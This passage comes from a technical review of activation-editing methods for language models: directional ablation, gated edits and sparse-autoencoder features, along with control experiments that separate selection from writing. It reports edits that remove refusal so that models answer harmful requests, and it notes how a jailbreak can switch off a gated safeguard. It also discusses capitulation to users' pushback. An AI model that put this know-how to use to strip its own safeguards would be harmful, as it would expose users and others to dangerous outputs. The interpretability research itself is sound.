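Sun and colleagues adapted it to make Llama-2-7B refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests rewritten to get past a model's refusal. They used everyday Alpaca prompts as the inputs to preserve. The refusal rate rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%, while average accuracy on unrelated benchmarks fell from 35.5% to 35.0%. They conclude that the constraint is too restrictive for changing behaviour. That may be right, because harmful and everyday prompts share most of their directions, and removing all the shared ones can leave little to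 distinguish the harmful prompts. But they edited only the MLP at one layer, so the effect could also be small because the edit changed so little of the model.

### Two criteria in Steer2Edit

Steer2Edit uses edits of the form λukᵀ and derives u and k from separate requirements. For u, Sun and colleagues require that the edit change a component's output only along the steering direction v, because the contrasting examples supplied evidence only about v. For any input t, the edit changes the output by λ(k·t)u, which is a multiple of u, so u must lie along v. This is almost a restatement of the requirement.

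The correlation criterion described earlier gives k = Wᵀv, so v and W determine both u and k. The method has separate criteria for selecting and writing, but once a researcher has chosen v, the two can't be chosen separately.

The freedom is in the strength λ. Sun and colleagues calculate the cosine g between v and the component's average output, then set

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − p, 0) / q

where p and q come from two tuning parameters. If p = 0.16 and q = 0.04, an attention head with g = 0.20 gets a strength of 1, and a head with g = 0.15 gets no edit. This threshold chooses among parts of the model, not among inputs. A head that receives an edit still has a linear score, with no cut-off. If λ is positive and the head writes away from v on some input, the edit pushes its output further away.

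The method made all three models below refuse a larger share of jailbreaks, but the loss of accuracy on other tasks varied. The first pair of columns gives the percentage of jailbreaks refused, averaged over two kinds of attack. The second pair gives average accuracy on tests of common sense, programming and school mathematics.

| Model | Refusal before | Refusal after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
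|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 49.9 | 88.2 | 35.5 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2-70B | 66.6 | 97.0 | 51.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.9 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 76.0 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost nearly a third of its accuracy. Activation addition did worse. At a setting that lowered accuracy by a similar amount, to 37.9%, it refused only 79.4% of jailbreaks. The 7-billion-parameter Llama also refused more safe prompts that merely look risky, 66.4% instead of 60.1%. Activation addition with about the same rate of false refusals stopped only 60.5% of jailbreaks.

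Sun and colleagues also replaced k while keeping the write direction and the strengths fixed. When k was the component's average input, Llama-2-7B refused 87.9% of jailbreaks, almost the same as before, but accuracy fell to 21.8%. An average input resembles most inputs, so the edit probably acted on nearly all of them. When k was the input direction that W amplifies most, refusal was only 66.4% and accuracy rose to 34.4%. The choice of inputs therefore mattered for safety in this model, and Mistral-7B showed the same pattern. It mattered much less for truthfulness in Gemma-2-2B, which gave between 55% and 57% truthful answers with all three choices. On the other tests, Wᵀv had slightly lower accuracy than the other two choices.

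### Fixing the gates before the writes

ALOE, the method Li and colleagues propose for changing facts, gives each edit a gate inside the MLP. With t̄ for the internal vector t rescaled to length one, the block's output becomes

Wt + g₁(t̄)u₁ + g₂(t̄)u₂ + …

Each edit has its own write vector uᵢ, and its score in the general form is −gᵢ(t̄). The gate gᵢ depends on how the projection of t̄ onto an address vector aᵢ compares with a threshold. Above the threshold, it rises smoothly towards 1, following a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve. Li and colleagues set any sigmoid value below 0.001 to exactly zero, because a smooth gate would otherwise add a small amount of every edit to every output.

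They build the edit in stages:

1. They train the addresses on rewordings of each request, unrelated prompts, and prompts about the same subject but a different fact. For an edit to a person's birthplace, a question about that person's employer is a hard negative example because it shares the name.
2. They let the model generate text and adjust each address on the internal vectors that arise, which differ from those on prewritten prompts.
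3. They set each threshold so that, where the examples can be separated, the worst negative example gives a gate of zero and the worst positive one gives 0.9.
4. They freeze the gates and fit all the write vectors together.

The joint fit is needed because gates overlap. If a request for edit A opens gate A to 0.9 and gate B to 0.3, the output receives 0.9u_A + 0.3u_B. The fit has to choose u_A with the contribution from u_B already included. It starts from the formula

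U = YG₊ᵀ(G₊G₊ᵀ + κG₋G₋ᵀ + μI)⁻¹

The columns of U are the write vectors, and Y holds the output changes that the edits should produce. G₊ and G₋ hold the gate values on positive and negative examples. The term with κ penalises writes that would act on negative examples, and the one with μ penalises large writes in general. Further training then adjusts only U.

In tests, almost all the protection for benign inputs came from the gates. Removing the penalty on negative examples changed no measure by more than half a point, probably because the gates were already zero on most of those examples, which makes G₋ zero, so the penalty has no effect. Removing the threshold calibration instead lowered locality by 96.5 points. Locality measures how well unrelated answers stay unchanged.

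Across three models and three benchmarks, ALOE produced the new fact on 95.5% to 99.9% of the original requests, with locality of 0.981 to 1.000. But it answered only 22% to 47% of reworded requests correctly. Gate traces for Llama-3.1-8B explain most of the failures. The average gate value was 0.860 on original requests and 0.057 on rewordings, so most rewordings never received the edit. AlphaEdit, which uses linear scores, answered 80% to 90% of rewordings correctly in the same model, but its locality was only 0.33 to 0.58.

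For more than half of the prompts that should have been unaffected, the activation at the last layer did not change at all. For a minority it changed a good deal, so the median change was zero but the mean was 11.5%.

Separating the gate from the write makes errors easier to diagnose. If the gate stays closed on a reworded request, selection has failed, and better write vectors wouldn't fix it. The write is at fault if the gate opens and the answer is still wrong.

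### Encoders and decoders

Sparse autoencoders learn both parts without a researcher naming a concept first. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a long list of features, of which only a few are active on any token. Each feature has an encoder vector e, a threshold b and a decoder vector d. In a common design its value is

f(x) = max(e·x − b, 0)

The network rebuilds the activation as a sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value, plus a constant vector. To ablate one feature, a researcher can subtract its share:

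x′ = x − f(x)d

The encoder and threshold select the inputs to change, and the decoder determines what is added to the activation. Training adjusts the encoder to detect when the feature is needed and the decoder to supply the feature's contribution, so their vectors can differ in the same way as a filter and its pattern.

Suppose two features have decoder vectors d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). The activation 3d₂ = (1.8, 2.4) contains none of the first feature, but its projection on d₁ is 1.8, so ablating d₁ directly would damage it. An encoder e₁ = (1, −0.75) scores 0 on d₂ and 1 on d₁, so it leaves 3d₂ alone. Its length is 1.25, which Samanta and colleagues proved is the minimum amplification needed to spare a direction whose cosine with the ablated one is 0.6. Noise along the encoder therefore affects the score more, but if the noise is small, the threshold can remove it, which no linear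 edit can do.

The threshold also makes the removal incomplete. With b = 0.5, the activation 2d₁ + 3d₂ has a feature value of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so subtracting 1.5d₁ leaves 0.5d₁. Some designs avoid this by using the full value of e·x once it passes the threshold, but the size of the change then jumps at the threshold, as it does in CAST. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so removing d is not guaranteed to change the behaviour a researcher cares about.

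### A gate multiplied by a projection

In image models, Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, combined an explicit gate with a projection. Their method, CARE, stops an image generator from drawing a target such as Snoopy. It edits the vectors that carry information from the words of a prompt into the picture. If x is one of these vectors and r is the vector recorded for the target,

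x′ = x − γ(x) · (q·x / q·q) · q

The gate γ(x) is a sigmoid of the cosine between x and r. The vector q is r with reduced overlap with a small set of concepts to keep, such as other characters. In the strictest version, q is the component of r orthogonal to all of them. Any x made up entirely of the kept concepts then has q·x = 0 and doesn't change, whatever the gate's value. Centered Ablation applies the same idea to a single kept direction, the benign mean.

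The projection produces the exact zero here. A sigmoid gate reduces the change to other inputs that don't resemble the target, but it never quite reaches zero. The experiments used a softer q that only approximates the strict version. After Snoopy was erased, the match between the images and the word "Snoopy" was 19.42 with CARE and 20.28 with an earlier method that used r itself, compared with 28.51 without any edit. CARE also distorted Mickey Mouse images less than the earlier method did (4.43 versus 5.72).

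Protecting the kept concepts too strongly can prevent the erasure. In a small test with the actor Bruce Lee, strong protection left the match score at about 30, close to the unedited model's 30.77, while a slightly weaker setting lowered it to 17.19. Upman and colleagues also found that erasure got worse when the kept concepts were closely related to the target.

### Is the gate worth it?

A gate can leave most benign activations unchanged because it can be zero across a whole region. A linear score is zero only on a flat surface, and benign activations are scattered, so few will lie exactly on it. A gate can also be combined with any write vector. Dang and Ngo's best detector of harmful prompts was a poor direction to ablate, but this matters much less if the detector is only used to open the gate.

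The main drawback of a gate is that it applies the full change even when it opens by mistake. Suppose benign projections on r follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and target projections are near 7. Ablation changes benign activations by an average squared amount of 1. A gate that subtracts 7r and wrongly opens on 2% of benign inputs changes them by an average squared amount of 0.02 × 49 = 0.98, which is about the same. But ablation makes small changes to nearly all benign inputs, while the gate makes large changes to 2% of them. If small changes have little effect on later layers, ablation may do less harm. CAST's refusals of harmless prompts rose by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, so an error rate of 2% is realistic.

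A gated edit also leaves any target it misses completely unchanged. A jailbreak that slightly lowers a prompt's projection will slightly weaken ablation, but it can switch a gated edit off entirely if the prompt was near the threshold. Reworded requests had this effect on ALOE even though no one was trying to evade it.

Gates also need more parts than ablation alone. Ablation requires one direction, which a researcher can build into the existing weights. For each condition, CAST adds a vector, a choice of layer, a threshold and a choice of whether to act above or below that threshold. ALOE runs inside the model without an outside classifier, but its storage and computation grow in proportion to the number of edited facts.

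A score such as max(a·x − b, 0) is exactly zero when a·x is below the threshold b and rises gradually above it, so small differences between inputs cause only small differences in the edit. The researcher still has to choose b. A higher b leaves more benign inputs unchanged, but it also leaves more of the target behaviour in place.

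## Which experiments tell selection and writing apart?

Directional ablation uses one vector, r, to set both how far each activation moves and the line along which it moves. If ablation stops refusal and leaves answers to harmless prompts intact, either role of r could explain either result. The harmless answers might stay intact because their activations barely move, or because later layers make little use of r on those prompts. An experiment can separate these explanations only if it changes one role and keeps the other fixed.

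### A factorial design

A factorial experiment varies two or more factors and tests them in combination. For an edit of the form x′ = x − s(x)w, the factors are the selection score s(x) and the write vector w. Directional ablation uses s(x) = r·x and w = r.

To change only the writing, a researcher can keep the scores and replace the write vector with a random unit vector u:

x′ = x − (r·x)u

Every activation then moves exactly as far as under ablation, but along an arbitrary line. To change only the selection, the researcher can keep w = r and replace each score with one of these:

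- the mean of all the scores, so that every activation moves equally far
- the score of another prompt, drawn by shuffling the scores across prompts
- the average score of the prompt's group, which depends only on its true label

Oracle LEACE sets its scores from labels in this way, apart from its choice of zero point.

Suppose half the prompts are harmful and half are harmless. Their projections on r average 7 for the harmful prompts and 0 for the harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The table gives the average squared movement under each edit and what the edit leaves along r. The last row ignores the small overlap between u and r.

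| Edit | Average squared movement | Average left along r, harmful | Average left along r, harmless | Standard deviation left within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 25.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 12.25 | 3.5 | −3.5 | 1 |
| Shuffled scores | 25.5 | 3.5 | −3.5 | 3.8 |
| Scores from labels | 24.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Random write vector | 25.5 | 7 | 0 | 1 |

A constant shift equal to the mean score, 3.5, produces only half the average squared movement that ablation does. A constant shift of 5.05 would match ablation's average, but would leave the harmless prompts' scores further from zero.

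Replacing the write vector with a random one moves harmful activations as far as before, but along a different line. If the model keeps refusing, distance alone isn't enough to stop refusal, and the line of movement matters. If it stops refusing, many disturbances of that size would do the same, so the success of ablation is weak evidence about r. The same edit on harmless prompts tests why ablation affects their answers so little. If both edits preserve the answers equally well, it's probably because the activations move so little. If only ablation preserves them, later layers tolerate changes along r better than changes along other lines.

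If using the mean score for every input stops refusal but changes harmless answers much more than ablation does, then writing along r is enough to stop refusal, and selection explains ablation's milder effect on harmless answers. Arditi and colleagues' comparison of ablation with subtracting the difference in means suggests that this is the case.

Shuffling the scores among prompts breaks the link between what a prompt contains and how far its activation moves, so some harmless prompts receive scores near 7 and some harmful prompts receive scores near 0. The researcher can then check whether the change in a harmless answer follows the score the prompt received or the prompt's own projection. If it follows the received score, the size of the movement accounts for the damage.

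Replacing r·x with a score based only on a prompt's label tests whether selection needs to know more than which of the two groups the prompt belongs to. If the label scores work as well as r·x, the differences in r·x among harmful prompts add nothing useful. If ablation works better, there are two possible reasons, and this experiment can't show which is correct.

### Selection and complete removal come together

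After an edit that writes along r, the remaining projection is

r·x′ = r·x − s(x)

Subtracting s(x)r from an activation x, where r is a unit vector, leaves a component of r·x − s(x) along r. This is zero for every input only if s(x) = r·x, the score that ablation already uses. If ablation outperforms scores from labels, it may be because ablation fits the change to each prompt, or because it removes everything that later layers could read along r. Changing the score can't separate these explanations, because any other score also makes the removal incomplete. Replacing the write vector r with a nearly orthogonal vector u has the same problem, since it leaves almost all of r·x in place.

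The write vector has more freedom if it keeps a component along r. Let v be a random vector at right angles to r, and use

x′ = x − (r·x)(r + v)

The projection on r is again zero for every input, because r·(r + v) = 1. This edit keeps ablation's scores but also moves activations along v. If v has length one, every activation moves 1.41 times as far as under ablation. If damage rises by more than this extra distance would normally cause, that would suggest r is an unusually safe direction to write along.

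The researcher can also add movement only where ablation causes little. Starting from the ablated activation, the edit could add 7v to harmless prompts and nothing to harmful ones. All the activations would then have no component along r and would have moved by about 7. If harmless answers now changed as much as they do when the researcher subtracts the difference in means, small movements would explain why ablation changes harmless answers so little. The reverse test, removing r from harmful activations while barely moving them, is impossible because removing a projection of 7 requires a movement of at least 7.

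Moving the zero point, as affine concept editing does, changes the selection but still removes every difference along r. In the example, setting every projection to 7 instead of 0 would move the harmless activations most. But it would also give them the projection of a typical harmful prompt, so both the selection and the destination would change.

Selection is easier to separate from writing when researchers need only linear guardedness. Mean projection and LEACE both equalize the class means and write along δ, but they use different selection vectors. Comparing their effects on refusal, with the same zero point, would vary selection while holding linear removal fixed. The two edits would still leave different amounts of variation along δ within each class.

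### Why ablating a random direction is a weak control

Researchers often compare ablation of a chosen direction with ablation of a random one. If only the chosen direction changes the behaviour, they conclude that the direction matters. This test is too easy to pass in a high-dimensional space, because an activation has hardly any component along a random direction.

In d dimensions, the squared cosines between an activation and d perpendicular axes add up to 1. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so its squared cosine with the activation averages 1/d, and its typical cosine is 1/√d. In 4,096 dimensions the typical cosine is 1/64, so ablating a random direction moves an activation by about 1/64 of its length. Ablating a direction at a cosine of 0.3 moves the activation by 0.3 of its length, about 19 times as far.

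In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Dang and Ngo found that the refusal direction has an average cosine of 0.43 with harmful activations and −0.21 with benign ones. Because the activations have 4,096 dimensions, ablating a random direction would change harmful activations about 27 times less than ablating the refusal direction, and benign activations about 13 times less. This control would therefore probably leave most behaviours intact, whatever the refusal direction represents.

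A random direction u is also less selective. When activations share a mean m that is large compared with the differences between them, the projection u·x is close to u·m for most tokens. Ablating u therefore shifts most activations by a small, nearly constant amount. Ablating a random direction as a control differs from the original edit in size, selection and writing, so if it fails to reproduce the edit's effect, we can't tell which of the three differences matters.

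Making the control stronger doesn't repair it. To match a direction at a cosine of 0.3, the edit would have to subtract 19 times the random projection:

x′ = x − 19(u·x)u

This leaves −18(u·x) along u. The component along u is now reversed and 18 times its original size, so the edit is no longer an ablation.

Removing more random directions increases the size of the change only slowly. In a d-dimensional space, a random span of k dimensions contains on average k/d of an activation's squared length. With 16 dimensions out of 4,096, that is 1/256 of the squared length, or about 1/16 of the length. Two ablations of equal rank, which remove the same number of dimensions, therefore don't necessarily change an activation by the same amount.

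### Matched controls

A better control holds constant the property that a researcher wants to rule out as an explanation. If that property is the size of the movement, the control can subtract (r·x)u instead of (r·x)r, where u is a unit vector in another direction. Each activation then moves as far as it does under ablation, but along a different line. This tests whether the line of movement matters, without removing any particular component of the activation.

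To test whether ablating any prominent direction would have the same effect, researchers should ablate another direction that the model uses, such as the difference in means for an unrelated concept or a principal component. Projections onto it should be similar in size and spread to those onto r for the same prompts. This direction replaces r in both selection and writing, so the comparison can show whether r is special as a whole, but not which of r's two roles makes it special.

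An experiment with an explicit gate needs a random gate that opens equally often as a control. A gate can preserve benign text simply by acting on fewer tokens, and the control shows how much of the benefit comes from that alone.

### Changing the gate and keeping the write

Work on memorization, in which a language model reproduces passages of its training text word for word, offers a partial test of the selection score. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, use separate vectors a and w for selection and writing. Their edit is

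x′ = x − β(a·x)w if |a·x| is above a threshold, and x′ = x otherwise

The number β sets the strength. For comparison, the researchers removed the threshold and kept both vectors. They tested both versions on small language models from TinyMem, a benchmark suite for memorization, at eight levels of noise in the training data. The models reproduced no memorized passages with either version. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, averaged 62.4 with the threshold and 65.6 without it. The difference was between 2.4 and 4.1 points at every noise level.

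Zhang and colleagues call the version without a threshold uniform, but in their formula the size of the edit still depends on a·x, as in ablation. The experiment therefore compares a score that has a cutoff with one that is proportional throughout. It suggests that many small changes to benign text do some harm, and that ablation does this harm too. It can't show whether the threshold also weakens the edit, because both versions reduced memorization to zero.

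The same paper contains a version of the label test. On Pythia-2.8B, the researchers let the gate open only at positions where the text matched a memorized passage. The model reproduced 8.5% of passages exactly with the ordinary gate and 9.7% with this restriction, compared with 53.5% for the unedited model in a similar test. Edits at the labelled positions therefore achieve nearly all of the suppression.

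Perplexity fell from 24.69 to 22.38 under the restriction, almost to the unedited model's 22.35. This part of the result is less informative because ordinary text contains few memorized passages. A gate that opens only on those passages would leave ordinary text nearly unchanged, whatever the edit wrote.

Zhang and colleagues also compared two gates. One opened only from the second consecutive token above the threshold. The other opened on a single token, with its threshold raised until both gates opened equally often. The two-token gate reduced reproduction by 49.0 points and the single-token gate by 45.4. With either gate, the model got about 3.3% of the tokens it had previously predicted correctly in other text wrong.

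The comparison removes the most obvious confound, but not all of them. In this version of the method, the change grows with the distance between the score and the threshold, so raising the threshold also makes each change smaller. The smaller changes may explain part of the 3.6-point gap.

Matching the rate matters because a gate that opens on every input only sets the strength. The next table compares the single-token and two-token gates at the same threshold. The second and third columns give the share of passages or questions on which the gate opened at least once. The last column gives the share of correct results on other inputs that became wrong. These results are tokens for Pythia and final answers to mathematics questions for Qwen.

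| Model and gate | Opened on memorized, % | Opened on other, % | Fall in reproduction, points | Correct results made wrong, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, single-token | 96.9 | 78.4 | 52.3 | 5.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B, two-token | 89.4 | 49.7 | 49.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, single-token | 100.0 | 100.0 | 45.8 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-token | 89.3 | 83.7 | 14.8 | 4.9 |

In Pythia, the stricter gate left other text alone and kept most of the suppression. In Qwen, the stricter gate opened almost as often on other questions as on memorized ones. It removed the harm and most of the benefit, as a weaker edit might also have done.

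### A good classifier that makes a poor gate

A second test with equal rates comes from reasoning models, which write long chains of thought and often interrupt them with checks that begin "Wait". Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, built a direction that discourages these checks and added it at paragraph breaks, with a length proportional to that of the activation. On the GSM8K mathematics test, this made a small Qwen3 model generate 45.8% less text and lowered its accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Accuracy fell more on harder problems, possibly because some of the discouraged checks would have corrected mistakes.

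Vitenko therefore added a gate to spare the useful checks. A linear classifier read the activation at each paragraph break and predicted whether the model was about to start a check that would correct a wrong answer. Given one break before such a check and one other break, the classifier ranked the first higher 84% of the time. When it predicted a useful check, the method skipped the edit at that break and the next three. As a control, the method skipped the edit at the same share of breaks, chosen at random.

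The two gates ran on 400 difficult questions from the MATH benchmark, with four samples per question. Accuracy was 1.0 point lower with the classifier than with random skipping (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +0.6). The classifier's gate also saved fewer tokens (20.1% versus 29.5%). Choosing the breaks with a fairly accurate classifier therefore gave no measurable benefit over choosing them at random.

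The rarity of useful checks may explain much of this. Only 1.8% of the episodes of doubt Vitenko labelled corrected a wrong answer. If the classifier's scores follow bell curves of equal spread, a threshold that catches 80% of useful checks also flags about 29% of everything else. If 1.8% of the cases were useful checks, only about one flag in twenty would be right, and useful checks are even rarer among all paragraph breaks. The edit also changes the activations the classifier uses later in the answer, so a classifier fitted on unedited text may become less accurate.

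Vitenko also tried to make the write more selective by building the direction only from checks that had changed nothing. The resulting direction was nearly identical to those built from useful checks or from all checks (cosine 0.98 to 0.99), and it behaved like the original, so this attempt didn't test a different write.

### Changing the write and keeping the gate

The VERS experiments also changed the write while keeping the schedule and relative size of the edit fixed. On 997 GSM8K questions that the model reliably solves, the fitted direction reduced token use by 42.9%. None of the three random vectors of the same relative length reduced it, and one made the answers 18.9% longer. This control is much fairer than ablating a random direction, because adding a vector moves the activation by the vector's full length whatever its direction.

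A random control can fail to show a difference when both edits are too strong, or exaggerate one when the control is too weak. In a test of single edits, Vitenko added a vector a quarter as long as the activation just before the model wrote "Wait". The model started its next paragraph with doubt 96.5% of the time without an edit, 94.1% with a random vector and 74.2% with an edit meant to make it continue. Vitenko chose this small size because larger control edits also suppressed doubt.

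*Steering Recurrent Reasoners at Inference Time with Readout Feedback* (Kamiya, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) tests both factors in one system. It studies three small networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes by repeatedly updating one vector per cell. The edit pushes the vectors of unsolved cells apart, more strongly when the network currently predicts different contents for them. A gate delays the push for some initial steps, then weakens it as the predictions become confident.

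They first replaced the push with random vectors of the same length and kept the gate's rule. In three of the six combinations of network and puzzle, the original push gave higher accuracy than the average of three random ones, by 4.1, 8.3 and 11.1 points. The other three showed no clear difference. The gate's values could still differ, because the gate depends on predictions that diverge once the pushes differ.

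A second experiment fixed the gate's values as well. Kamiya and colleagues recorded them from a run without the push and replayed them in every condition. They then removed from the push the component that most directly separates cells with different contents. Removing a component also shortens the push, so they made two comparisons:

1. They compared the remaining push with the original push, shortened to the same length.
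2. They lengthened the remaining push to the original length and compared it with the unmodified original.

On Sudoku, removing the component lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.3 points in the first comparison and by 7.0 to 18.3 in the second. On mazes, two networks lost 8.9 and 11.0 points in the first comparison and 12.2 and 22.4 in the second, while the third showed no clear change. Since the gate values and the lengths matched, the losses are good evidence that the direction of the push mattered. But we can infer little about refusal directions from this result, because these networks don't generate language and the push depends on the other cells instead of following one fixed vector.

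Their tests of the gate also show why changes should be tested together. With the original push, the network AKOrN solved 78.8% of the mazes. Starting the push immediately lowered this to 63.8%, and ignoring confidence lowered it to 75.0%. If these losses added up, making both changes would lower accuracy by 18.8 points. Instead, accuracy fell by 48.8 points, to 30.0%. One half of the gate had been compensating for the absence of the other, and testing one change at a time would have missed this. Selection and writing could interact in the same way.

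### Comparing directions of equal size

Other vectors besides random ones can replace the write vector, and random vectors may be the least demanding choice. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared several vectors of equal length in one Llama and one Qwen model. Each vector was added once, at one layer and one token, so the edits involved no selection and differed only in the vector they wrote.

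The main vector was a function vector, which averages the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. The Llama task was to translate English words into Spanish, and the Qwen task was to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense. The researchers added each vector to 64 prompts with scrambled demonstrations and measured how much this shifted the model toward the right answer. A score of 1 means that adding the vector produced the same gain as copying in the activations of a correct prompt at every remaining layer.

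Two of the four comparison vectors came from the difference between correct and scrambled prompts for the same task, one for the individual prompt and one averaged over other prompts. The third was the function vector of a different task, and the fourth was random.

In Llama, the task's own function vector scored 0.82, while the comparison vectors scored between −0.32 and 0.09. In Qwen, the task's vector scored 0.54, the random vector scored 0.18, and the other three vectors, including one from a different task, scored 0.61 to 0.67. With only the random control, both models would have seemed to respond specifically to the task's vector. Testing specificity in Qwen therefore required a control that had structure the model uses, as well as the same length.

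The function vectors were also 77 times as long in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama, as the typical difference between activations on a correct and a scrambled prompt. When Shih and colleagues shortened them to that typical length, the scores fell to 0.007 in Qwen and 0.017 in Llama. Directional ablation only removes an activation's existing projection onto the direction, so a write vector that works when added at a very large size may do little at the size ablation allows.

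For edits that remove several directions, the best control is to remove a span along which activations extend. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) groups activations into regions around observed examples. When activations at layer 14 were moved away from the regions of harmful prompts and towards those of benign prompts, Gemma-2-2B gave substantive answers to 28 of 32 harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 29 of 32.

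Removing a random span of the same rank would be a weak comparison for such an edit, for the reason already given. A span built from benign regions is a stronger comparison, because the model's activations vary along directions taken from benign prompts. If removing the benign span changed the activations about as much but left refusal in place, the size of the change would probably not explain the edit's effect on refusal. The edit towards benign regions still changes selection and writing together, so neither control would separate them.

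Joad and colleagues found that adding directions from different refusal categories gave similar trade-offs between refusing the right requests and refusing too many. Addition uses no score, so this suggests the directions are partly interchangeable as write vectors. They were less interchangeable under ablation, since removing the safety direction left many other refusals in place.

Incomplete removal explains the pattern as well as the idea that the directions differ mainly in which inputs they select. At a cosine of 0.5, which is typical of these directions, removing one category's direction leaves another's with 87% of its length, which may be enough for the model to still refuse.

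### The cells that remain empty

No published experiment seems to cover the whole design for directional ablation of refusal. The table shows where the closest studies fit in it.

| Selection score | Write vector r | Random write vector of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| r·x | Directional ablation | Empty |
| Same for every input | Subtracting the difference in means (Arditi and colleagues) | Empty for refusal; Vitenko tested random additions to reasoning models |
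| Shuffled across prompts | Empty | Empty |
| From true labels | Empty for refusal; Oracle LEACE does this for concept erasure | Empty |

Arditi and colleagues' comparison only partly fills its cell, because the two edits acted on different numbers of layers. They also subtracted a constant equal to the distance between the group means (7 in the example at the start of this section), not the mean score (3.5).

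Sun and colleagues tested different selection vectors in a weight edit, which is close to the experiment in another cell. But their edit strengthened refusal instead of ablating it, and the size of the change varied with the selection vector.

The empty cell in the first row would be the easiest to fill, since it requires only the scores that ablation already calculates and a few random vectors. Applying the edits at every layer complicates the comparison, because their total sizes can differ. Each repeated ablation removes only what the preceding block wrote along r, so if three blocks write 2, 3 and 2 units, ablation removes 7 in total. An edit that writes along u leaves the component along r in place, so recalculating r·x at each layer would give scores of about 2, 5 and 7 and move the activation by 14 units in total.

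A researcher can avoid this by recording the scores during an ablated run and replaying them with the other write vector, much as Kamiya and colleagues replayed their gate values. Shuffled scores should also come from a recorded run, and the researcher should shuffle them only within one layer and one token position, because typical projections differ across layers and positions. It would also help to evaluate a fixed answer under each edit before letting the model generate its own. Once a generated token changes, every later token has a different context, and the recorded scores no longer match the text.

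## What does a selective edit show about the meaning of the direction?

Suppose that ablating r changes a model's behaviour on inputs with a concept C, such as harm, and leaves its behaviour on other inputs alone. Ablation acts most strongly on the inputs with the largest projections on r, so some selectivity would appear even if r represented something other than C. The selective change is therefore not enough to show that r represents C or that the model needs C to produce the behaviour.

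### How a correlate can look like the concept

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first measures how harmful a request is, and the second how much it concerns chemicals. The model refuses whenever the chemicals coordinate is above 2 and does not use the harm coordinate. The table shows the effect of ablating r = (0, 1).

| Request | Activation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a poison | (5, 4) | refused | answered |
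| How to bake bread | (0, 0) | answered | answered |
| How to store bleach safely | (0, 4) | refused | answered |
| How to stalk someone | (5, 0) | answered | answered |

The bleach and stalking questions show that r doesn't represent harm, because each has one of the two properties without the other. A researcher who tested only the poison and bread questions would think r did represent harm, because the edit stops refusal of the harmful request and leaves the harmless one unchanged.

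This problem arose in a study of capitulation, which is when a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, asked eight chat models trivia questions and then pushed back in four ways: with simple doubt, an appeal to an expert, distress, or what other people think. For each question, they subtracted the mean activation when the model held firm from the mean when it gave in, which cancels the content of the question. But each model saw each kind of pushback only once per question, so the episodes they compared always differed in the kind of pushback too. The resulting direction could partly represent the user's wording.

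Aamir and Bin Adil found signs of this. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, 57% of the attention heads in the first layer separated the two outcomes better than their chance thresholds, compared with 25% in the middle third of the layers. First-layer heads have combined information across tokens only once, which is too early to represent whether the model will give in. As a check, they fitted a separate direction within each kind of pushback. The pairwise cosines between these directions were all positive, so the directions share something beyond the wording, but in this model the cosines were as low as 0.10.

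### Features a probe reads and features the model uses

Even if r tracks C, the model may not use everything that a classifier can detect along r. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth direction t in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. They instructed the model to answer incorrectly when asked whether statements were true or false. At layer 20, a random true statement had a higher projection on t than a random false one 98% of the time. Ablating t there changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction affects behaviour.

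They then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activation into 16,384 features and ranked these in two ways. The first ranking was by alignment, the size of t·d, where d is a feature's decoder vector. The second was by how much a small change in a feature's value would alter the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

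The next table shows the results of ablating 16 features at a time. The last column gives the relative change in the projection on t.

| Features ablated | Answers changed, % | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Highest alignment | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Largest contribution to the probe | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

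The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's reading three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but they changed only half as many answers. With 54 features from both rankings, the share of changed answers rose to 27%.

Alignment is a poor guide to how ablating a feature changes answers, partly because it measures only the write vector. Ablating a feature subtracts f(x)d, so the edit also depends on the selection score f(x), and a well-aligned feature that is rarely active contributes little. The features with the largest contribution, which Tiwari and colleagues chose by combining f(x) with alignment, changed the most answers. But inactivity can't be the whole explanation, because ablating the most aligned features removed 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the features high in both rankings.

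The contrast was smaller when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Features high in both rankings then changed 12.2% of answers, and features high only in alignment changed 8.5%. These results also come from one model and one layer.

The changed answers raise a doubt about the name "truth direction". In a test on 800 statements, ablating the features high in both rankings turned 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so there were few "False" answers to change, but the ablation still changed a larger share of the "True" answers (12%) than of the "False" ones (4%). In this test, the features acted more like evidence for answering "True" than like a representation of what is true.

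### Three reasons for an unchanged output

The other premise of the argument is that ablation doesn't change the output on inputs without C. The output can stay unchanged for three reasons, which have different implications for r.

| Explanation | What measurements would find | What follows |
|---|---|---|
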